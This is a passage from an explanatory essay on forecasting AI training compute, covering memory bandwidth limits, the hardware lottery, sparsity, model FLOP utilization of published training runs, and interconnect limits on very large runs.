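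The same study contains evidence for counting FLOP. For square matrices with about 4,096 rows or more, running time rose in proportion to FLOP. It did not for small matrices, where running time depended more on memory and on the time needed to start each operation. Large language models do most of their arithmetic on large matrices.

In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) measured how much of the time spent training a transformer (the architecture behind BERT and GPT-2) goes on work other than matrix multiplication. They trained one layer of BERT-large on NVIDIA's V100 chip with PyTorch, a standard software library, and sorted its operations into three groups.

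| Type of operation | Share of FLOP | Share of running time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 99.80% | 61.0% |
| Normalization (rescaling a set of numbers together) | 0.17% | 25.5% |
| Element-wise operations (changing each number separately) | 0.03% | 13.5% |

Per FLOP, normalization took about 245 times as long as matrix multiplication, and element-wise operations took about 740 times as long. Even if matrix multiplication took no time, the layer would still take 39% as long, so faster arithmetic could speed it up by a factor of 2.6 at most. Ivanov and colleagues merged successive operations so that the chip could pass results along without writing them to memory, and they changed how the program arranged its data. The layer then trained 1.30 times as fast as with general-purpose software. The FlashAttention algorithm similarly reduces memory transfers when computing attention.

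For a forecaster, though, 39% is a small correction. The layer takes about 1.6 times as long as its matrix multiplications alone, and an estimate that assumes chips reach 40% of their peak speed already allows for overheads of that size. The correction should shrink as models get wider, because the matrix multiplication in a layer grows roughly with the square of its width, while most of the other work grows in proportion to the width. BERT-large has a width of 1,024, an eighth of LLaMA 3-70B's. Faster arithmetic units enlarge the correction, because they shorten only the matrix multiplications.

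### Arithmetic has outgrown bandwidth

In 1995, William Wulf and Sally McKee predicted that memory would increasingly limit how fast programs run, because processors were improving faster than memory. Gholami and colleagues trace the term "memory wall" to this argument. Suppose a program finds 80% of its data in fast memory and fetches the other 20% from slower main memory. If each fetch takes more than five times as long as an operation, the fetches determine the running time, and faster arithmetic doesn't shorten it.

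Gholami and colleagues found that this had continued. Over 20 years, the peak speed of server hardware grew 3-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold. In total, arithmetic became about 60,000 times as fast, memory 100 times and interconnect 30 times. The corner of the roofline therefore moved to an intensity about 600 times as high. A program with just enough intensity to reach the first machine's peak would, if unchanged, reach less than 0.2% of the last machine's peak.

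Part of this growth came from using numbers with fewer bits. Gholami and colleagues credit the move from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic with a more than tenfold increase in computing speed, and a 16-bit number also takes half as long to fetch. Ma and Patterson avoid this complication by comparing only 64-bit arithmetic. Between 2012 and 2022, the speed of 64-bit arithmetic on NVIDIA chips rose 80-fold and memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. The ratio between them, which sets the corner of the roofline, therefore rose 4.7-fold in ten years, or about 1.4-fold every two years, compared with 1.9-fold in the longer series.

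Ma and Patterson expect the gap to keep widening. The evidence from NVIDIA's 2026 chip, Rubin, is more mixed. The table compares Rubin with the H100, using per-chip figures from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years*.

| | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | 990 | 4,000 | 4.0-fold |
| Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes per second) | 3.35 | 22 | 6.6-fold |
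| Links between chips (trillion bytes per second) | 0.9 | 3.6 | 4.0-fold |
| Memory capacity (gigabytes) | 80 | 288 | 3.6-fold |

For 16-bit work, bandwidth grew faster than arithmetic from the H100 to Rubin, so the corner of the roofline fell from 295 to 182 FLOP per byte. If Rubin's arithmetic figure assumes sparsity, as the H100's headline figure does, the drop would be larger.

The gap between arithmetic speed and bandwidth widened at lower precision. NVIDIA rates Rubin at 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for training and 50,000 trillion for running models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, these are 3.5 and 5 times the speeds of Blackwell, the preceding generation. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Rubin Most Advanced AI Platform* reports that memory bandwidth rose 2.8-fold over Blackwell and link bandwidth doubled.

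Smaller numbers partly make up for this because they need less bandwidth. A 4-bit parameter takes half a byte, so generating text for one user takes 4 operations per byte instead of the 1 needed with 16-bit parameters. Leaving caches aside, an H100 would need about 295 users to keep its arithmetic busy, in either 16-bit or 8-bit. Rubin would need about 180 in 16-bit, but in 4-bit it would need about 400 at the training speed and 570 at the higher 4-bit speed. Whether the memory gap grew or shrank between these chips therefore depends on whether 4-bit and 16-bit operations count as the same unit.

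Trends in peak arithmetic can therefore either overstate or understate progress on memory-bound work. They overstated it during the decades that Gholami and colleagues studied. From the H100 to Rubin, a trend in 16-bit FLOP/s would have understated it, because FLOP/s rose fourfold while memory-bound work could speed up 6.6-fold.

Bandwidth is still expensive. Both chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. According to Ma and Patterson, the H100 has five stacks and Rubin has eight, so a factor of 1.6 in the bandwidth increase came from buying more stacks. They report that the price of this memory rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, because taller stacks are harder to manufacture. The price of standard memory fell by about half between 2022 and 2025, but standard memory is much slower. A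 forecast that extrapolates falling prices per FLOP omits the rising price of this essential component.

### Hardware with less emphasis on arithmetic

Ma and Patterson, both at Google, think current AI chips are poorly suited to text generation and propose improving memory and networks instead of arithmetic. (David Patterson also co-wrote the TPU v4 paper, so the two papers are not fully independent.) One proposal is to stack flash memory, the kind phones use for storage, in the same way as high-bandwidth memory. By their rough comparison, such a stack would hold 512 gigabytes, compared with 48 for a stack of high-bandwidth memory, and read data at the same rate.

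Flash memory wears out when a computer writes to it often, and each read takes microseconds to begin. It would suit a model's parameters, which don't change while the model is running, but not the key-value cache, which grows with every token. The proposal would let one chip serve a larger model, but it wouldn't remove the limit that long conversations impose.

Another proposal is to place processors close to the memory or stack the two vertically. Stacked chips are hard to cool, and Ma and Patterson suggest running the arithmetic units more slowly as one remedy, which does little harm when the units are mostly waiting for data. The resulting chip could generate text faster than current ones despite its lower peak speed, but a forecaster tracking peak FLOP/s would record it as a decline in performance.

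These are research directions, and earlier attempts to get around the memory limit had problems. Cerebras and Groq built chips that kept all their data in fast on-chip memory. Ma and Patterson report that language models soon became too large for it, and that both companies had to add external memory.

### What to count instead

In *Transformative AI and Compute*, Lennart Heim proposes separate metrics for a computer's logic, its memory and the connection between them. He would measure logic by operations per second, along with the number format, price and energy use. He would measure memory by capacity and the connection by bytes per second. He also mentions traversed edges per second, a benchmark that tests communication and computation together by measuring how quickly a machine can follow links through a large network of data.

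Heim says AI hardware has a "processing overhang", meaning that chips can perform more operations than their memory and links can supply with data. More bandwidth would then increase useful computing power even if peak FLOP/s stayed the same. He advises forecasters to adjust peak speeds for utilization and to watch memory bandwidth more closely. He also suggests studying trends in MLPerf training times, which include the effects of memory, links and software but exist only for models that people already train.

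A 2026 proposal would replace the single trend in computing power with a separate model for each class of chip, including conventional AI chips, chips built around on-chip memory, and chips that compute inside or beside their memory. For each class, analysts would record what currently limits its design, manufacture and use, and estimate what would happen if engineers removed that limit.

Proponents of the tracking method recognise that even bandwidth isn't a universal measure. Graphcore's IPU, for instance, scores zero on high-bandwidth memory although its on-chip memory is very fast. The method is at an early stage, and its proponents accept that conventional chips will probably dominate until 2028, so extrapolating from those chips may not cause large errors before then. The case for the method is stronger over the decades that Cotra's forecast covers, but nobody yet knows what classes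 of chip will exist by then.

Defenders of FLOP can reply that a list of metrics doesn't provide a threshold to forecast against. Suppose machine A can perform 2,000 trillion FLOP/s and move 3 trillion bytes per second, while machine B can perform 1,000 trillion FLOP/s and move 6 trillion bytes per second. For a workload that needs 100 FLOP per byte moved, the roofline model gives A 300 trillion FLOP/s and B 600 trillion. At 1,000 FLOP per byte, A reaches 2,000 trillion and B only 1,000 trillion. Separate trends for arithmetic and bandwidth therefore don't show which machine is closer to running a transformative system unless the forecaster knows how many FLOP that system needs per byte.

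A forecaster could specify the requirement's intensity as well as its total FLOP, then use the roofline model to calculate a price. Suppose a dollar buys enough time on a chip to perform 10¹⁸ FLOP or move 3.4 × 10¹⁵ bytes, the same ratio as on an H100. A requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP at 1,000 FLOP per byte then costs $1 trillion, because arithmetic limits the speed. At 30 FLOP per byte it costs almost $10 trillion, because moving the data takes almost ten times as long as the arithmetic. The threshold is still a single number, in dollars, but calculating it requires an estimate of data movement, which varies with the chip and which Cotra's anchors don't provide.

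A tenfold error is small compared with the spread of Cotra's distribution. But if a forecaster assumes that chips run at their peak arithmetic speed, the error always makes the estimated cost too low, because memory limits can only raise the actual cost. If the forecaster instead assumes a fixed utilization of, say, 40%, the error can go either way. The estimate will be too low if future training consists largely of generating long sequences, and too high if developers find ways to raise utilization above 40%.

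## The case that hardware decides which algorithms succeed

The roofline model estimates how fast a chip can run a given program. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that hardware also influences which programs researchers write. The title refers to cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. An idea that loses can look like a failure for decades. If she is right, forecasters have based their estimates of how much computation AI needs on a biased sample of algorithms.

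### The long wait of neural networks

One of Hooker's early cases is Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable computer in 1837. Nobody built it, partly because he struggled to make parts precise enough. Engineers rediscovered several of his ideas about a century later, when they had suitable electronic components, so the project's failure was weak evidence about the quality of his design.

Hooker's main example is neural networks. By 1989 researchers had used backpropagation, the method that computes the backward pass, to train convolutional networks. Yet deep networks did not become widely successful until the early 2010s. Hooker blames the general-purpose processors (CPUs) of the time. A CPU can run any complicated sequence of instructions, but it fetches its data through a single narrow channel to memory, and training a network with many layers quickly used up that channel's bandwidth.

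Hooker says most specialised computers in the 1980s favoured logic programming. That suited symbolic AI, in which programmers wrote facts and rules by hand, usually in the languages LISP and Prolog. Researchers who worked on neural networks had to use lower-level languages such as C++. A few companies and laboratories made neural network chips in the 1990s, but there were too few buyers to pay for new versions.

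The hardware that eventually worked was the graphics processing unit (GPU), developed for video games. GPUs perform many simple operations at once, as matrix multiplication requires, and researchers began training networks on them in the 2000s. In an essay for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind contrast two projects from 2012. Google trained networks on tens of thousands of CPU cores, while AlexNet, the image classifier that drew many researchers to deep learning, was trained on two GPUs. The networks were different, so the comparison doesn't give a conversion factor between CPUs and GPUs.

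The long delay has other explanations. The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* says the ideas of the 1980s and 1990s needed large datasets as well as powerful computers. Hooker herself reports that microprocessors became about a thousand times as fast between 1980 and 2010, so neural networks may have succeeded late partly because they needed more computing power, whatever hardware supplied it.

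If neural networks only needed more arithmetic, a forecaster in 1989 could have stated the requirement in FLOP and predicted when CPUs would reach it. If they needed parallel chips, the predicted date would have been too late, because the forecast wouldn't have accounted for GPUs. The historical record doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### Why specialised chips make unusual ideas expensive

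For several decades, almost every program ran on CPUs and benefited when they improved. Designers had little reason to make a specialised chip, since the next generation of CPUs might overtake it. As CPU progress slowed, they turned to chips that speed up particular operations, above all matrix multiplication.

Suppose two algorithms take equally long on a CPU, but a new chip runs the first 50 times as fast and the second only twice as fast. The second algorithm would have to do a twenty-fifth of the work to match the first one's speed on the new chip, even though it is no worse than before.

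Designers have good reasons not to build a chip for the second algorithm. Hooker cites estimates that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and that it pays off only if people use it for more than three years. Matrix multiplication is a safe investment because companies already run neural networks in their products, whereas an untested algorithm has no customers.

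Researchers respond by choosing ideas that suit the chips. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg describe how researchers recast all sorts of problems as chains of matrix multiplications so they can immediately use decades of work on compilers (the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip). *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) adds that when a kind of model trains efficiently, it attracts better tools, larger versions and more investment. Over time its dominance can look theoretically necessary, even if it partly reflects convenience.

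### Capsule networks

Hooker's more recent example comes from *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, in which two Google researchers, Barham and Isard (2019), describe their trouble with capsule networks. Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton introduced this design for image recognition in 2017.

A unit in an ordinary network outputs one number, such as how strongly it detects an eye. A capsule outputs a list of numbers, which can also describe the eye's position and angle. Each capsule sends its output mainly to the capsules in the next layer whose estimates of the whole object match its own. The designers hoped this would help a network recognise objects from unfamiliar angles.

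The convolutional capsule, an operation that applies the same capsule weights at many points of an image, ran reasonably well on a CPU but badly on GPUs and Google's TPUs. The problem was mainly software. GPUs and TPUs need careful scheduling to run fast, so engineers hand-tune a small number of common operations, called kernels, and the convolutional capsule wasn't one of them.

Barham and Isard tested compilers that generate new kernels automatically. For an ordinary convolution, the kernel found after an hour's search was still eight times slower than it should have been. In another case, a compiler took about 17 minutes to find a kernel that beat hand-tuned code. That wait is tolerable for one kernel, but a full model can contain many, and researchers keep changing their models.

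The fastest solution was to build capsules out of operations that the standard software libraries already supported. This meant copying and rearranging about 100 times as much data as necessary. The useful arithmetic would be the same, so an operation that should perform 300 FLOP per byte would perform only 3. On the roofline, an H100 could then reach only 1% of its peak speed.

Barham and Isard conclude that relying on large, inflexible kernels holds back research. Their experience is good evidence that unusual ideas are hard to try, at least with the compilers of 2019, but it doesn't show that capsule networks would otherwise have succeeded. According to Papernotes' *Capsule Networks*, capsule networks reached an error rate of 0.25% on handwritten digits but scaled poorly to natural images. Slow kernels made it harder to find out whether larger capsule networks would do better, and they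 might not have.

### When multiplying by zero takes as long as anything else

Sparsity is a clearer test because researchers already know how to make it work. Many of a trained network's weights (parameters) matter very little, and a developer can "prune" them by setting them to zero. A program can skip multiplications by zero, so pruning half the weights halves the FLOP. The sparsity is called unstructured if the zeros can fall anywhere in a matrix.

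But skipping half the operations doesn't halve the time. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models with Moderately Unstructured Sparse Weight Matrices* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when about half the weights were zero, no existing GPU program for sparse matrices beat ordinary dense multiplication, which performs every operation. Each remaining FLOP therefore took at least twice as much chip time as a dense one.

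One reason is that the H100's fast matrix units can skip zeros only if at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero. The doubled "sparsity" speed in NVIDIA's specifications depends on this pattern. Forcing a model's weights into it makes the model's predictions worse. Lu and colleagues report that Llama 7B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 5.47 before pruning. With half the weights pruned by the same method, it was 6.88 if the zeros could fall anywhere and 11.3 if they had to follow the pattern.

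The chip also needs the positions of the remaining weights. A thousand 16-bit weights take up 2,000 bytes. If pruning removes half of them, the remaining 500 take up 1,000 bytes, but storing a 16-bit position for each adds another 1,000, so pruning saves no memory. A program can instead store one bit per original weight to mark whether it is zero, which takes only 125 bytes. The chip then has to decode those bits on its general-purpose cores, which are much slower than its matrix units.

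Lu and colleagues avoid much of this with a program that fits most of the remaining weights into the two-in-four pattern, moves about 18% of them into empty slots nearby and handles the last 1% separately. They say it is the first to run faster than dense multiplication on a modern GPU, and they tested it on generating text for small batches. When the chip has to process many tokens at once, as it does when reading a long prompt, the program is still slower than the dense one. So a FLOP in the pruned model can be worth more or less than half a dense FLOP in chip time saved, depending on what the model is doing.

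Pruning after training has a limited effect on forecasts. When 70% of its weights were set to zero, Llama 7B's perplexity rose to 68.8 even with the better of two pruning methods, which makes the model almost useless. A chip that handled unstructured sparsity perfectly would therefore reduce the computation for such models by a factor of about two, which is less than the uncertainty in almost any term of Cotra's formula.

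Larger savings may be possible if developers train models to be sparse. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) at Sakana AI and NVIDIA tested this on feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and perform most of a large model's FLOP. They added a small penalty for nonzero activations (the numbers that pass through the network) in these layers, which made more than 99% of them zero with almost no loss of accuracy. A model with two billion parameters then processed text 20.5% faster and trained 21.9% faster.

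The speedup would have been larger if running time followed the FLOP count. A feed-forward layer in these models has three matrices. The program must multiply by the first in full to find out which activations are zero, but it can then skip nearly all the work on the other two. If feed-forward layers account for two-thirds of a model's FLOP, this removes about 44% of the total and should make the model 1.8 times as fast, compared with the 1.2 times that Cetin and colleagues measured. The measured speedup for processing text grew with model size, from 17.0% at half a billion parameters, so larger models may gain more than these results show.

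Batching makes it harder to benefit from sparse activations. Suppose each token uses a random 10% of a layer's units. A chip generating one token can skip 90% of the weights in the second and third matrices. A chip serving 32 users at once has to read about 97% of those weights, because almost every unit is used by at least one of the 32 tokens. In practice, different tokens often use the same units, which reduces the problem.

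Designers can also make an algorithm practical by changing the model to suit the chip. *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) measured feed-forward layers with 90% sparse activations on a GPU. These layers ran 2.06 times as fast as dense ones with a standard first matrix, and 3.31 times as fast with a redesigned first matrix that has fewer parameters. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) applies a similar idea to training, using a new activation function that produces zeros in a pattern the GPU can skip.

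Hooker predicted in 2020 that the next few generations of chips or software would correct the bias against unstructured pruning. Six years later, they have only partly done so. Some of the bias may be inherent to digital chips rather than a historical accident, since any digital chip needs position data for the scattered weights that pruning leaves.

### Machines with no natural FLOP count

A sparse network still has a FLOP count, even if it is a poor guide to running time, but some unconventional computers have no FLOP count.

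Analog in-memory chips store weights as physical properties of a grid of devices, such as their electrical conductance. Applying voltages to the rows produces currents that add up along the columns, so the grid multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers without separate digital operations. A grid with 256 rows and 256 columns replaces about 131,000 digital FLOP in one step, if the analog result is accurate enough to count as the same calculation.

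Neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of nerve cells, raise a different problem. Their units send signals only when something happens. Take a layer with a million connections, in which 1% of the input units send a signal at a given moment. The chip adds up about 10,000 weights and does nothing else. A conventional chip would perform two million FLOP for a dense layer of the same size. A forecaster could credit the neuromorphic chip with either number, and they differ by a factor of 200. (The brain also works with sparse signals, which complicates attempts to express its work in FLOP.)

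These machines haven't displaced GPUs. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, a survey by Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), finds that converting between analog and digital signals can cancel the energy savings of analog chips. Attention also includes steps that the grids in these chips don't speed up. The survey finds that neuromorphic chips save energy most reliably in always-on sensors that record occasional events. Converting an ordinary dense network to run on a neuromorphic chip adds overhead and can make the network's signals less sparse.

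A forecaster can therefore ignore both kinds of chip for the next few years. Ignoring them over several decades is harder to justify, and no fixed conversion factor would help if one of them succeeded. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg mention a less exotic possibility, an accelerator called Stella Nera that replaces multiplications with table lookups and additions.

### What a requirement "with 2020 algorithms" describes

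If Hooker is right, Cotra's estimate of the compute required with 2020 algorithms applies to those algorithms in combination with the chips they ran on. The scaling laws behind the estimate come from networks that ran fast enough on GPUs and TPUs for researchers to train them at many sizes. Nobody has comparable curves for algorithms that ran slowly on those chips.

This selection biases the estimate upward. The algorithms people have tested are only some of the possible ones, so the true minimum requirement may be lower than the lowest found so far but can't be higher.

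An algorithm that needs fewer FLOP can still cost more to train on existing chips. Suppose a familiar algorithm needs 10³⁰ FLOP, and current chips supply 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, so training costs $1 trillion. An unfamiliar algorithm needs only 10²⁹ FLOP, but it runs at a twentieth of the speed on the same chips and costs $2 trillion, so the familiar one is the better choice. Then a company builds a chip that runs the unfamiliar algorithm at full speed for the same price, and the cost of training falls to $100 billion. Nobody could have predicted this drop from trends in GPU prices. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* similarly argues that growth in compute will depend more on which kinds of accelerator succeed.

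The main obstacle in this example is finding out that the algorithm works, not paying for a new chip. Even if the chip cost $800 million, ten times Hooker's upper figure, it would save $900 billion. On unsuitable chips, though, a $100,000 experiment costs $2 million, and the algorithm's advantages might appear only in much larger models. Hardware is therefore a greater barrier to unproven ideas than to proven ones, which chip makers have a reason to support.

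### Is there a better algorithm waiting?

Critics of the hardware lottery can fairly ask for an example of an algorithm that would beat today's networks on different hardware. Hooker admits that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded under other conditions. *The Giant Hippocampus*, which largely accepts her argument, says the lottery changed which ideas became cheap and convenient enough to dominate, but did not prove that the alternatives to the transformer were superior. Neural networks are still the clearest case of a better idea losing for decades, and one case is not enough to estimate how large the bias is today.

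Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offers another reply in his essay "The Bitter Lesson". As Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg summarise it, the algorithms that make the best use of growing computing power eventually win. On this view, deep learning succeeded because it kept improving as developers gave it more computation. OpenAI's GPT-3 is an example. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on that model, points out that in 2020 it was more than ten times the size of any earlier network, and that the diminishing returns many people had expected didn't appear.

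Sutton's argument explains why a method that can't use more computation loses, but not which of two scalable methods would win, because that depends on what kind of computation gets cheaper. Between 1990 and 2005, for example, someone applying his argument to CPUs would have had little reason to pick neural networks. The argument is therefore compatible with a hardware lottery among the methods that scale.

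Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg are divided over whether the hardware lottery still matters. If almost everyone uses similar matrix hardware, ideas compete on more equal terms, and improvements to that hardware help the whole field. But anyone whose idea needs different hardware is shut out, and researchers may not notice what they are missing. They prefer to make successful chips more general, as NVIDIA did when it made graphics chips programmable for scientific work. *AI+HW 2035* likewise recommends hardware built from reconfigurable, lower-level operations. Such chips would narrow the gap between familiar and unfamiliar algorithms, making FLOP easier to compare between them.

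Hooker's later work is more about whether more compute helps than about which kind is used. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, revisits the old debate over whether bigger is always better. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. She attributes much recent progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as having a model write out its reasoning or learn from a larger model's answers. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, highlights the essay's point that Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters.

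But parameter counts can exaggerate such gains, because developers often train small models on more text. By the 6ND rule, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, while one with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens takes 3.8 × 10²⁴. The smaller model has 4% of the parameters but uses 19% of the compute. Hooker's examples also compare models from different years, so they show that algorithms improved, which Cotra and Davidson both allow for, but not that extra compute has stopped helping. Mertens and colleagues found that extra compute accounted for most of the performance of frontier models up to early 2025.

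Defenders of FLOP can also use Hooker's argument. If only algorithms that suit matrix hardware reach a large scale, the systems developers build will use chips in similar ways. A FLOP in one large transformer is worth about as much as a FLOP in another, and chips have shaped much of the design of even newer architectures such as Mamba and mixture-of-experts models. This selection makes FLOP a more consistent unit across the algorithms forecasters can observe, although it also keeps other algorithms out of their view.

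How far ahead this holds depends on how long chips last. Chips take two to three years to develop and stay in use for more than three, so those that designers are starting now will still be running in five or six years, and most large models until then will have to suit them. Cotra's median date was three decades away when she published it, which is enough time for several generations of chips and at least one change as large as the move from CPUs to GPUs.

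## How much of a chip's peak speed a large training run gets

If most large models use chips in similar ways, their training runs should achieve similar utilization, and forecasters could estimate useful speed by multiplying peak FLOP/s by a constant. Developers have published enough figures to check this for pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

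### Calculating utilization

Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues (2022) at Google introduced the usual measure, model FLOP utilization (MFU), in *PaLM*, their report on a language model with 540 billion parameters. MFU counts only the operations the model itself requires:

MFU = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

Google trained PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, on 6,144 TPU v4 chips that together processed about 238,300 tokens per second. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that takes 6 × (5.4 × 10¹¹) × 238,300, or 7.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The chips had a peak of 275 trillion FLOP/s each, or 1.69 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s combined. The model FLOP utilization (MFU) was therefore 45.7%, or 46.2% if the count includes attention.

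The figure rises to 57.8% of the chips' peak if it includes the recalculation of discarded intermediate results. MFU excludes this work because otherwise a developer could raise the score by recalculating more, without training any faster.

Chowdhery and colleagues also calculated the MFU of three earlier models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Dubey, Jauhri and colleagues, 2024) gives MFU values for Llama 3. Meta's *The Llama 4 Herd* (2025) gives a speed of 390 trillion FLOP/s per chip for Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens for a model with 37 billion active parameters, which works out to 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip. NVIDIA's H100 and H800 have the same peak speeds at 8-bit and 16-bit precision. The 8-bit peak is twice the 16-bit peak, so the table shows both. The Behemoth entry is based on the assumption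 that Meta used H100s.

| Model | Chips | MFU, 16-bit peak | MFU, 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | V100 | 21% | – |
| Gopher (2021) | TPU v3 | 33% | – |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2022) | A100 | 30% | – |
| PaLM (2022) | TPU v4 | 46% | – |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | H100 | 38–43% | 19–22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | H800 | 35% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (2025) | H100 | 39% | 20% |

As a share of the 16-bit peak, the highest value in the table is 2.2 times the lowest, and from PaLM onwards the ratio is only 1.3. A forecaster who assumed 31% for every model in the table would be wrong by a factor of at most 1.5, which is small beside Cotra's range of many orders of magnitude. But developers choose whether to publish these figures, so the table may over-represent efficient runs.

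The choice of peak affects measured utilization more than most of the engineering does. Meta trained Llama 3 with 16-bit arithmetic and Behemoth with 8-bit arithmetic, and each chip ran at about 400 trillion FLOP/s in both runs. Dividing that speed by the peak for each format gives a utilization of about 40% for Llama 3 and 20% for Behemoth. An MFU figure is therefore hard to interpret unless its author states which peak it uses.

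### What the chips send each other

All of these runs used thousands of chips, and much of the lost speed comes from dividing the work among them. *Report on Frontier Model Training* says that every simple way of splitting the work eventually hits a bottleneck as developers add machines. Developers combine four methods, which put different loads on the interconnect.

In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process part of the batch. After every step, the copies must combine their gradients, the corrections that the backward pass calculates for each parameter. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that each copy must receive about two numbers per parameter per step, however many copies there are.

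Tensor parallelism splits each matrix among chips. Each chip then computes only part of every sum, so the chips must exchange and add their partial results several times in each layer. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers and passes its output to the next group. Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold its experts. Pipeline and expert parallelism need much less communication than tensor parallelism because they send a token's numbers between chips without adding up results from many chips.

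For most of the Llama 3 training run, Meta arranged 16,384 chips as 128 copies of the model. Each copy had 16 pipeline stages, and each stage had eight chips that split the matrices among them. If every number takes two bytes, each chip receives about 13 gigabytes of gradients and updated parameters per step through data parallelism, but about 240 gigabytes through tensor parallelism. Over a network link that delivers 50 gigabytes per second, the tensor traffic would take almost five seconds of a step that lasted about six. The links inside a server are about nine times as fast and carry it in about half a second, so developers usually keep tensor parallelism within one server.

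Pipelines need little bandwidth but leave chips waiting. If a batch goes through 16 stages in one piece, only one stage works at a time and the others are idle. Developers therefore cut the batch into smaller pieces, called microbatches. With p stages and m microbatches, the idle share of the time is

(p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

With 16 pipeline stages, chips are idle 48% of the time if the batch is split into 16 microbatches and 19% if it is split into 64. But each stage must read its parameters again for every microbatch, so very small microbatches make the chips memory-bound.

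Engineers have found ways to avoid much of this idle time. One is to give each stage several separate groups of layers, so that a microbatch passes through the pipeline more than once. With four groups per stage, 16 microbatches leave as little idle time as 64 did before, but the chips must communicate more. Another is to postpone the part of the backward pass that calculates gradients for a stage's own parameters. No other stage needs those gradients, so a chip can calculate them when it would otherwise be idle. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, this can eliminate the idle time if there are almost twice as many microbatches as stages, but it takes about twice as much memory.

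Using more chips on a batch of the same size also gives each chip a smaller share of it. When Meta did this, going from 8,192 chips to 16,384, MFU fell from 43% to 41%. Failures waste more time. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, although Dubey and colleagues report that the chips still spent more than 90% of the time training. MFU normally describes a run while it is working, so if the chips train 90% of the time, an MFU of 41% averages out to about 37% of peak over the whole period. If a run used a million chips that each failed as often, it would have a failure about every three minutes.

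### When runs become too large for the interconnect

The published runs cover a narrow range of sizes compared with long-range forecasts. Llama 3 took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the median of Cotra's lowest anchor is 10²⁸. Nobody can test runs of that size yet, so Erdil, then at Epoch AI, and Schneider-Joseph built a mathematical model of them.

Their model treats a neural network as a stack of matrix multiplications. For a run of a given size, a program tries every combination of the four kinds of parallelism and picks the fastest, accounting for bandwidth and delays within and between chips. The run has to finish in three months, and the training data contains 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of compute.

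Under these rules, a model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the tokens and therefore 100 times the FLOP. To train it in the same time, the developer needs 100 times as many chips. But the matrices and the batch grow more slowly than the number of chips, so each chip gets smaller blocks to multiply. Halving every side of a block cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data to move only to a quarter, so as blocks shrink, moving the data eventually takes longer than doing the arithmetic.

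Erdil and Schneider-Joseph define the limit as the point where MFU falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For dense models on H100s, they put it at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run that size would take 2.6 million H100s three months, even if each sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. They put the limit for the older A100 higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A server with eight H100s has about three times the arithmetic speed of one with eight A100s, but its network connection is only twice as fast.

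Beyond the limit, extra chips still speed up training, but by less than before. If the developer splits the work in three dimensions, utilization falls roughly with the cube root of the number of chips. Eight times as many chips then run at half the utilization and train the model four times as fast, so each FLOP costs twice as much.

Extra chips stop helping a three-month training run at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, because some operations have to happen one after another. A network with 100 blocks of two matrix multiplications each needs at least 400 matrix multiplications in sequence for every training step, half on the forward pass and half on the backward pass. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that each takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds and the run has time for at most 2.2 billion steps. With batches of four million tokens, the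 model can see at most 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough to train about 4.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. By the 6ND rule, that training takes 2.2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* calls this the "latency wall". Better hardware moves both limits, and the table shows how far it moves the first one for dense models.

| Hardware | Largest three-month run before utilization falls |
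|---|---|
| H100s with standard network | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
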